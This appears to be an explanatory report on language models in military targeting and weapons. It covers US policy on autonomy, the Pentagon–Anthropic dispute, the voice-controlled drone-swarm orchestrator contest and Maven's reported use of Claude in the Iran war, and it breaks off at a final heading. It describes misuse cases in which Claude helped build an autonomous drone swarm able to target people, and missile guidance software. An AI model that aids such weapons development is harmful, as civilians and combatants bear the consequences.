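# Large Language Models in Weapons and the Requirement of Human Control

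## Language models, autonomous weapons and what is in dispute

A large language model is a neural network, trained on text and often on images, that produces text, code or commands in reply to instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known examples. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 also uses the name Department of War) awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic has stated that the department and other security agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning, simulation and cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. None of those tasks directly fires a weapon. The dispute is over how directly such a model may be involved in using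 one, and what a human must still do when it is.

### Language models and the software already in weapons

Developers build a language model by feeding a neural network a very large body of text, cut into short pieces, and adjusting the network's internal numbers until it predicts the next piece well. Further training on examples of good answers makes it follow instructions. Because people can put almost anything into words, one model can summarise a report, answer a question about a photograph, write a program or fill in a mission order. The wider term is foundation model, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) defines as a general-purpose model that developers pretrain on large datasets and users then apply to many jobs. It defines frontier models as the most advanced of these.

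Weapons have long used other kinds of software. Guidance software compares the weapon's heading with the target's position many times a second and corrects the course. Older air-defence systems, such as the US Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, run on if-then rules that engineers wrote by hand, so the same input produces the same output and an engineer can trace why. In a paper addressed to Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation contrasts these rule-based systems with newer ones whose behaviour comes from training.

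An image classifier is one of those newer systems. It takes a picture and returns a score for each entry on a fixed list, such as "truck", "tank" or "person". As with a language model, nobody wrote down the rule it uses to tell a truck from a tank. But a classifier always performs the same task, and a tester can list every answer it can give. This is not possible for a language model, which accepts any instruction and can reply with any text.

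Weapons can do a great deal without a language model. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts and officials believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station. Stored images of the terrain could keep it on course, and as it approached, software trained to recognize objects picked the final target, such as a propane tank. The drone had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator. Its software ran on a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nothing in the account suggests that the drone used a language model.

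A language model by itself only returns text. An agent combines the model with a program that lets it call tools and act in steps. The program supplies a goal and a list of tools, which might include a database search, a map service and a command channel to a vehicle. The model outputs a request to use one of them. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and prompts it again, repeating this until the task is finished. No person needs to read the requests or results along the way, so an early mistake can affect every later step.

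The US company Scout AI has tried this arrangement with explosives. TechSpot, following an article in Wired, reported a test in which several agents issued commands to the software that drove and flew the machines. With no human intervening during the sequence, an off-road vehicle went to its waypoint, released its drones and directed them toward an unarmed truck, and the software cleared one drone to set off its charge on impact.

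### From detection to damage assessment

Armed forces divide an attack into stages, though the divisions and names vary. Suppose a missile launcher stands at the edge of a village. In detection, a sensor, such as a drone's camera, picks up an object there. In identification, analysts work out what the object is, whose it is and who lives nearby. In the decision stage, a commander, often with a legal adviser, decides whether to attack, when and with which weapon. Engagement covers the weapon's release, flight and impact. In damage assessment, analysts study new images to judge whether the launcher still works and whether to strike again.

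A language model could be used at several points along this sequence. Intelligence analysis is the point farthest from the weapon, and it supports detection, identification and damage assessment. A model used there summarises reports and intercepted messages for an analyst. The Pentagon's Maven programme began in 2017 with a related task, running image recognition on drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that, according to press reports in 2026, Claude was part of the Maven Smart System during the US war with Iran.

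Closer to the decision, a model can propose targets, rank them and suggest a weapon for each. Software that does this without releasing a weapon itself is a decision-support system. Most American military AI supports human decisions in this way. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) found mostly narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These applications have nevertheless significantly increased the speed and scale of US airstrikes in Iran. In an interview for Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026), the AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf distinguished decision support, in which a human receives the language model's recommendation and decides whether to act on it, from autonomous weapons, in which that step is automated.

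An orchestrator is software that turns a commander's plain-language order into tasks for a group of uncrewed vehicles. It operates between the commander's decision and the engagement. In February 2026 OpenAI joined two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected to compete in developing such software for drone swarms. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said OpenAI's model would only convert spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting.

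Finally, a language model can run on the weapon itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a drone swarm called "Serafim" that a small team of Russian freelancers set out to build with Claude's help. Claude wrote much of the code, while a separate, small language model on each drone would determine whether to attack, observe or return to base. The design allowed the onboard model to select targets, with "person" as one class of target, and to order detonation with no human involved. The team tested its software in simulation and loaded code onto development boards, which is well short of a fielded weapon.

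Frontier models are currently too large to run aboard drones. They need more memory than a drone can carry, and the chips that run them are heavy and expensive and use a lot of power. A drone could instead query a model in a distant data centre, but an enemy can jam the link. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, estimates that systems as capable as today's frontier models are at least one to three years from fitting aboard most drones. That estimate covers only physical fit. The models are also too slow for many fast drone tasks, and nobody has yet shown that they perform reliably in changing conditions.

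A language model can also contribute to a weapon without taking part in the sequence, by writing the weapon's software. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired one guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Rules about who approves an attack do not cover this use, because the model's work is finished before anyone launches the weapon.

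### Semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, with technical sophistication secondary. The kind of software inside a weapon therefore does not determine whether it counts as autonomous. Because states have not agreed on an international definition, the American terms widely serve as a reference.

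A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that a human has selected. With a "fire and forget" missile, for example, the crew chooses the target and the missile steers itself there after launch. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets on its own, while an operator watches and can halt an engagement. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that protects warships from incoming missiles, works this way when its crew sets it to automatic. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on their source. Its operators choose the area and the type of target, but not the individual radar.

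Soldiers and officials often call the cycle of sensing, deciding and firing the "loop". The human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of an operator-supervised one and "out of the loop" of an autonomous one. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that a weapon can meet without a human in the loop to approve each engagement.

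Both the Phalanx and the Harpy are decades old, and neither needs a language model. Missiles remain semi-autonomous as long as a human selected each target, however carelessly, even if a language model drew up the entire target list for a night of strikes. Some weapons fall between the categories. In Zaporizhzhia, people chose the petrol station and software apparently chose the point of attack within it. The legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim".

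The law of war applies to all of these weapons. The duty of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimise harm to civilians. Meeting these duties requires judgments about a particular place and time. Even if a classifier correctly identifies a propane tank, its output does not show whether the tank supplies an army or who is sheltering beside it.

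### The dispute

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic quarrelled openly over how the military could use the company's language models. The Pentagon wanted a contract term permitting any lawful use; Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government moved to shut the company out of defence work. The Pentagon's view is that only the law should limit how the models are used, and that the elected government should apply those limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, argued that the final say belongs to the government, not individual companies, according to a person familiar with the talks whom The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites. The developers' view is that a company may withhold its model from uses for which the model is unfit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that autonomous weapons may prove critical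 to national defence but holds that frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them today. OpenAI did sign with the Pentagon, but it too says its agreement rules out using its models to direct autonomous weapons, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* recounts. A third view, common among international lawyers and campaigners and shared by many governments, is that neither a ministry's policy nor a supplier's contract is a sufficient safeguard, and that binding law should define the human's role. Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls for a treaty with enforceable duties for states and liability for the companies that build the systems.

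### Whether a frontier model is already inside an autonomous weapon

On 21 April 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other frontier model, within autonomous weapon systems. This statement covers only the US military and leaves out smaller models and planning software outside the weapon. It also describes only what is publicly known, and there is little public information in this field. A month earlier, the Congressional Research Service noted that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

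Within those bounds, the finding appears to hold as of early December 2026, and no public report is known to contradict it. The autonomous killings that have come to light did not involve the US military, and the published accounts mention no language model. Besides the Zaporizhzhia strike, Castellanos-Jankiewicz recounts a 2024 attack near Bakhmut in which ten Ukrainian drones, with AI identifying the targets, killed at least two soldiers. The Scout AI test comes closer to contradicting the finding, because an American company let agents built on foundation models carry an attack through to detonation, but it was a trial against an empty truck and not a weapon in service. In August 2026, Steckler found that American drones still needed significant involvement from their pilots.

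Smaller language models could be used in autonomous weapons before frontier models are. According to GovAI, they can run on the drone itself without a radio link, though their abilities are narrower. The Serafim team was already setting up single-board computers for its project. If the Pentagon fielded a drone with a small language model on board, the April finding would still be literally true, even though a language model would be choosing targets.

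## How language models turn spoken orders into drone commands

The language model in an orchestrator can run on a computer near the commander, rather than on the drone, and pass its output to the vehicles' own software. The main attraction is that orchestrators could reduce the number of operators needed. Each drone now needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, and Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* points out that commanders cannot spare that many troops. The US military has been testing groups of robots for more than a decade, but the Navy's SWARM trials put about a dozen autonomous boats through very simple manoeuvres, and its LOCUST drones followed choreographed ones. An orchestrator is meant to accept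 a new order at any moment, in plain English, from someone with no special training.

### One order, from speech to vehicles

Suppose a naval officer is guarding a harbour with four aerial drones, one of them armed, and two uncrewed boats. The officer says, "Search the harbour, report fast boats, engage nothing without my word." The steps below are simplified. Real products may merge or reorder them, but some part of the software has to carry out each one.

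First, a neural network converts the officer's speech into text. Wind, engines or gunfire can make it drop or swap words. The order has eleven words, and if the software drops "nothing", the last part becomes "engage without my word", which is close to the opposite of what the officer said. A tester who counts the share of wrong words would record an error of 9 per cent, the same as for a dropped "the". In January 2026 Breaking Defense wrote that voice control was probably the project's biggest challenge, because voice software still lagged behind text. It added that soldiers want voice control anyway because most people talk faster than they type, and in combat they need their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings. The officer can catch a mishearing by reading the transcript, but voice control is most useful to people who are not looking at a screen. The software could read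 the order back aloud, but this would take a few seconds more.

The language model then interprets the text, together with information that a program adds, such as the list of vehicles, their positions and battery levels, the named areas on the map and the commands that each vehicle accepts. The model has to resolve whatever the order leaves unclear. "The harbour" could mean only the inner basin or also the approaches, and "fast" does not specify a speed. When the difference matters, a well-designed system sends the officer a question. The danger is that the model instead makes a plausible assumption, which the officer will not see unless the software displays it.

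"Engage nothing without my word" is harder to handle than the rest because it is a standing limit that must stay in force after the search is over. An hour and thirty orders later, the program may have cut the oldest text from the model's input to save space, including the limit. The officer may also give an ambiguous order, such as "deal with the one by the pier", which could mean "attack it" or "send a boat to take a look".

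Next, the model writes its interpretation as a structured task list in a fixed format that other software can read. For the harbour order, the list might contain the following:

| Spoken words | Entry in the task list | Details the model supplied |
|---|---|---|
| "Search the harbour" | Drones 1 to 3 fly parallel lanes over the inner basin at 120 metres; both boats wait at the entrance | The boundary, the height and the choice of vehicles |
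| "Report fast boats" | Alert the officer to any vessel above 25 knots | The speed threshold |
| "Engage nothing without my word" | The weapon on drone 4 stays locked until the officer releases it | What counts as a release, and how long it lasts |

Software can force the model's output into the right format, so that every task has a vehicle, an area and a time, but the details can still be wrong. For example, if the model sets the speed threshold for an alert above 22 knots, a boat doing 22 knots will not trigger it, even if that is the boat the officer is worried about. The officer will see no alert, just as if the harbour were empty.

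Code written by engineers then checks the list against fixed rules. NextGenDefense reports that the Pentagon's requirements call for swarms that stay within clearly defined constraints set by the human operator. A rule checker can reject a route through closed airspace or a flight that would outlast the battery, and it gives the same result for the same input. But it cannot detect that the officer meant the approaches and not the inner basin, because both are within the permitted area.

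The harm a misheard word can do depends heavily on where the engineers put the rule about weapons. If the ban on firing exists only as a line that the language model wrote, one misheard word can remove it. The error does much less harm if every weapon starts out locked and only a separate action by the officer unlocks it. The weapon then stays locked, and the checker flags a task list that includes an engagement nobody has authorised.

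The officer now sees the plan, perhaps as lanes drawn on a map with a few lines of text beside it, and accepts, changes or rejects it. This is the last chance to review the whole order before anything moves. If the language model writes the text as a summary, it may describe the plan the officer asked for while the command list contains a different one. Filling in a fixed template from the list avoids this. Six vehicles fit on one screen, but an officer with sixty will be approving a summary whatever the design.

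Finally, the orchestrator converts each task into the command format that each make of vehicle uses and sends it out, and the autopilots steer the vehicles. If drone 2 is behind a row of cranes and misses the message, it carries on with its previous task while the officer's map shows it flying the new lane. The Pentagon's guidance to companies covers this case by requiring a realistic display of which links are working and what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control", as quoted by Breaking Defense.

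### Who picks the target

Twenty minutes later, a drone films a boat doing 35 knots and an alert appears. The officer says "stop that one", which is unclear if there are two boats in the picture. The officer could clarify the order by touching the boat on the map, which is one use for the touch-based input that the Pentagon wants alongside voice and text. If the officer picks out the boat and releases the weapon against it, a human has selected the target. The armed drone is then working as a semi-autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, even though a language model prepared everything up to that point.

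Other orders leave less to the human. One sample command in the contest guidance tells vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait, "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The command doesn't specify what counts as a threat or what the vehicles should do if one crosses, so a person or software has to decide. If software decides both and a weapon is then used, no person has selected that target.

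A Pentagon test from the same month shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell the two situations apart. In the first "Swarm Forge" experiment, on 8 January 2026, one lead drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the official video said the lead drone "will identify what needs to be hit", but Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Auterion's account is more specific and probably more accurate about this experiment, but a later version could let the lead drone choose the targets, as the video describes.

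### Running the model aboard

Jamming is the strongest reason to move the model closer to the vehicles. DroneDJ (2026) explains that battlefields are full of electronic interference and bandwidth is scarce, so each drone in a swarm needs considerable onboard computing power and has to operate semi-independently. Under the contest guidance, the orchestrator must work with intermittent connections and may eventually have to run without any cloud access. Breaking Defense expects the software will also need to adapt its plan to new information without stopping for instructions.

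The effect of a broken link depends on the order. Under the harbour order, a drone that loses contact keeps its weapon locked because it cannot receive the officer's approval. Its search reports also arrive late or not at all. At 35 knots the boat travels about a kilometre a minute, so an officer who gets the alert a minute late will look for it in the wrong place. Under the Line Bravo order, vehicles that lose contact can still use force, because they apply the condition themselves, and nobody can correct them.

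Memory limits keep frontier models off most drones for now. To produce each piece of text, a chip needs nearly all of the model's internal numbers, called parameters, in memory. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes. Engineers can round each parameter to four bits, which shrinks the model to 3.5 gigabytes, small enough for a compact computer board, though this may reduce the model's quality. A model with a trillion parameters would still need 500 gigabytes after the same rounding.

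Power is the next constraint. If a small quadcopter uses 100 watts to hover, adding a 25-watt computer raises consumption to 125 watts and shortens the flight by a fifth, before counting the weight of the computer and its cooling. A large desktop graphics card can draw more than 400 watts, which is more than four times what the drone uses to hover.

Delay also limits what a language model can control. If a model takes two seconds to answer, a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 40 metres before the answer arrives. That hardly matters for an order to search a harbour, but it is too slow for avoiding a crane. Designers can therefore run the language model once for each order and leave steering to small, fast programs, which on a typical drone correct the motors hundreds of times a second.

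The guidance's phrase about running without the cloud could also cover a model running on a ship, a truck or one of the larger uncrewed boats, which can carry a computer far too heavy for a quadcopter and send short commands to nearby drones. This shortens the radio link that an enemy has to jam but does not eliminate it.

Robotics researchers have also developed vision-language-action models, which more directly turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. Such models with a few billion parameters can produce several movement commands a second on a good graphics card, which is enough for slow flight if a conventional autopilot keeps the drone stable. Because these models produce no task list, the officer in the harbour has no plan to read before the drone sets off, and the rule checker has no entries to test. Engineers can still limit where the drone may fly and lock its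 weapon, but there is no longer a written plan in which a misunderstanding would be visible.

### The Orchestrator Prize Challenge

On 13 January 2026 the US Navy and two Pentagon bodies, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), opened a contest to build such software. The DIU brings commercial technology into the armed forces. The DAWG continues the work of Replicator, a programme that aimed to buy thousands of small autonomous drones but missed its delivery goal in August 2025. The DIU's announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), offered up to $100 million, which the government expected to divide among several winners.

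The software had to take voice, text and touch input and work with any make of vehicle, in the air, on land and at sea. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted people to command machines in plain language that sets out effects, constraints, timing and priorities. He also called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. Meeting that demanding standard in the harbour example would mean showing the officer the 25-knot threshold as well as the lanes on the map.

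Companies had until 25 January to apply to the Pentagon's contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, and those selected had to start testing within ten days of being notified. The contest was planned to run for six months in sprints, each covering a harder part of the problem. A company that failed to complete a sprint was eliminated, and no company could join after the first. Those that did well could move straight to follow-on contracts. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, lists five phases, from software development to real-world tests. The later phases include target acquisition and ultimately engagement, so companies had to decide how many of the phases they would take part in.

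OpenAI joined a team led by the defence company Applied Intuition. A document that Bloomberg reviewed for *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* supports earlier reports that OpenAI's models would only translate commands. DroneDJ calls this the "mission control" element and reports that an OpenAI spokesperson promised to ensure its tools were used in line with company policy. According to The Decoder, several defence officials told Bloomberg that they were worried about generative AI in weapons platforms and that it should translate commands, not control how drones behave.

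A model confined to translation does not pick the boat or release the weapon, but it can still influence which boats the officer considers. In the harbour example, translation alone set the search area and the speed above which a boat came to the officer's attention. A stricter version would let the model fill in only what the officer had said and make it ask the officer about anything missing. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's part in the contest works this way.

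SpaceX and xAI, both Elon Musk's companies, are reportedly working together on the entire project. Musk had earlier argued against making "new tools for killing people", according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026).

Anthropic also submitted a proposal while it was negotiating with the Pentagon over its limits on military use, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The bid was fairly consistent with the company's stated position, because Anthropic refused to support fully autonomous weapons and an orchestrator that waits for an officer's order is not one. The later phases of the contest would have made that distinction harder to maintain. At the end of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors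 from doing business with Anthropic, which left the company little chance of taking part in the contest.

Google's entry was among the successful submissions to the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, but on 11 February the company told the government that it would not continue. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. This sequence suggests that the review was a major reason for the withdrawal, but does not prove that it was the only one.

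No winner is publicly known as of early December 2026. On 19 November the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results when the contest was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The contest therefore appears to have overrun, since six months from the selection of companies would have ended in the summer. The announcement gave no test results. Without figures for misheard orders, the number of vehicles one person could handle and performance under jamming, it is impossible to judge how close any entrant has come to Donovan's standard.

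### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The orchestrator will probably belong to the new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico. The command is meant to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across all the armed services. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it is to have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that a service such as the Army or Navy has. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command's creation. The team's chief executive is Owen West, who took leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit for the job, and its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer.

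In the November announcement, Strasiser also described the orchestrator as software that "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". The Pentagon plans to field large numbers of cheap, expendable drones, and it acknowledges that capable vehicles will not bring an advantage unless troops can use them as one force. If the command gets its drones but the orchestrator does not work, it will again need an operator for each drone.

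Hegseth wants the new command to combine buying equipment with using it. Operators and entrepreneurs would work together in short cycles, and decisions and money would move closer to front-line units. This could help improve an orchestrator, because an officer whose order it has just misinterpreted is the best person to explain the problem to an engineer. It could also let units under time pressure decide how many confirmations to require. Each confirmation slows the operator down, and Donovan wanted both to attack at "increased speed and tempo" and to keep the human informed.

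Much of the command has not yet been set up. A one-page memo that West and Strasiser issued on 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for its initial operational capability. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they plan to confer with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December 2026 and to put forward a commander by 7 January 2027. A new unified combatant command needs authorisation in law. If Congress does not pass it, West and Strasiser wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so the Pentagon intends to go ahead with at least part of the plan even without that law.

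## How language models are used to find targets and plan strikes

A commander's staff must decide what to attack and with which weapon before an orchestrator has any order to carry out. Decision-support systems help by showing proposals on a screen, such as a ranked list or a suggested aircraft, and nothing happens unless someone acts on them. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System (Maven). Americans for Responsible Innovation calls Maven's target recognition a "non-lethal application with lethal implications", because the algorithm finds the targets and people decide what to do with them.

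### What Maven joins together

Google was an early partner in the Maven programme but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which specialises in combining data from many systems, took over as the main contractor. The most detailed public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, including drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The number has since grown.

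Many of these sources had their own data formats, so analysts used to move between separate terminals and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the programme, said his staff had spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Maven puts the data from all of them on one map, along with the positions of friendly forces and information about civilians.

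In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, but the exercise result measures productivity, not the rate of mistaken targets. However, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm to civilians in Somalia. The Somalia experiments took place before Maven had a language model, so this finding applies to the programme and not to Claude.

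The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

### Computer vision, language models and the human's part

Computer vision models first find possible targets in live video and mark each with a yellow box, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user then selects a target and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm proposes and ranks the options, and the user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. None of this requires a language model, and CSIS does not describe the ranking algorithm as one.

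Maven uses language models through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects a model to the data. Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, after Palantir and Anthropic announced a partnership in November 2024. Users could ask Claude about the data in ordinary language, upload documents for analysis and build assistants with access to Maven's tools. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the government's mapping agency, said language models can also look for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

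Suppose vision software detects trucks at the same depot on nine nights. A language model could connect those detections with an intercepted message about a delivery and label the depot a "probable resupply point". An analyst can check each detection by looking at the picture, but checking the label takes longer because the analyst has to read the message and decide whether it refers to that depot.

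Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes a larger role. By this account, commanders can have Maven, which includes Claude, list targets of a chosen type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list, all within minutes. Klare does not separate Claude's contribution from that of the rest of Maven.

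Humans check labels, choose a target and a weapon, and order the strike. According to Vision of Humanity, an officer who reviews the recommendations either authorises the strike or forwards the target package for further approval.

### Venezuela and Iran

In January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that the Pentagon had used Claude in the raid. CSIS, summarising the press coverage, adds that the Pentagon used it through an unspecified Palantir system. These reports do not establish what Claude did. It could have summarised intelligence weeks beforehand or helped planners during the operation.

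Under Secretary Emil Michael later said that Anthropic had asked Palantir about the use of its AI in the raid, according to Fortune (2026). The question suggests that Anthropic could not see how the military was using its model on a classified network. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the question made officials worry that the company might try to restrict some uses. The Pentagon then asked its AI suppliers to let it use their AI for all lawful purposes.

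The evidence is stronger for the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources familiar with the military's use of AI, who confirmed that US forces used Claude in the opening attack and were still using it days later. The Washington Post's report, which appeared in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), also relied on people familiar with the system.

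Officials have confirmed less than this. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that US forces were using a variety of AI tools to sift data, but named none. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has publicly credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Michael told CBS News that the department used Claude for tasks including synthesising documents and making supply chains more efficient. Official statements therefore establish that AI and Maven were used in the war, but reports of Claude's part in it rely on unnamed sources, whom several news organisations found independently.

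Accounts of what Claude did also differ. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal list that includes "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven with Claude suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. But CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* cites a source directly familiar with Claude's military capabilities, who said that its main task was sifting and summarising intelligence reports and that humans still drove targeting. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that commentators were apparently mistaken to treat Claude as the main driver of American targeting, and that Maven mattered more.

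These accounts are compatible if the coordinates and rankings came partly from other software in Maven. The best-supported conclusion is that Claude helped process the intelligence behind the target lists. It reportedly nominated or ranked individual targets, but this has not been established.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures do not show how much the language model contributed, because the pace also depended on having enough aircraft, missiles and crews. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that traditional arms companies had supplied 98 per cent of the weapons and that the United States could fight a war without AI, although this would be "less desirable".

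Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Cooper also said humans always make the final decision on whether to engage a target. Anthropic's terms for government customers required the same. Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for the UK and Europe, told the BBC that responsibility "always remains with the military organization", according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. The public can learn from these statements who approves a strike, but not how long that officer has to decide or what is on the screen. The statements also don't establish whether AI had any part in the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war.

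### The 2025 contracts and GenAI.mil

*Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the July 2025 contracts called for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to help develop AI workflows for important national security missions. Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that only Anthropic had a model on the classified networks until late February 2026, when xAI became the second company approved for classified settings. By then OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use their tools in any lawful scenario. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract after the company refused to do the same.

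Most military employees encounter language models elsewhere, on a portal called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model available, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, but the dispute interrupted that plan.

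GenAI.mil is mainly an office tool. Its models are approved for sensitive but unclassified data, and the military version of ChatGPT is meant for planning, policy, logistics and administrative documents. One official complained of getting as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, partly because the official could not build agents on GenAI.mil. The number of people on the portal is therefore a poor measure of how many use a language model for targeting.

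### Which models run on classified networks now

Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude, according to a Reuters report cited in ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Engineers replacing Claude have to test these again, because instructions that produce a careful summary from one model may produce a different summary from another. Any new model also needs approval for the classified network.

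In March 2026 a Marine Corps colonel said that the corps would not use Claude in Maven (Janes, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). By 10 September, Michael said, about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models and all of the Maven work had moved "months ago". Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A federal appeals court then upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*), so Claude is unlikely to return soon.

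Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google all have agreements to supply classified networks, including those Maven uses. ChatGPT and Grok therefore appear to be the main language models in Maven as of early December 2026. However, Michael led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, and users' preferences don't show how accurate the models are.

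It is also unclear to outsiders who is now in charge of Maven, and therefore who is responsible for a change of model or a faulty prompt. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the system, recently became the Super Intelligence Office after Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Its website no longer lists anyone below its two most senior officials. In November, Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who directs the Maven Smart System (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

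### Between advising and selecting

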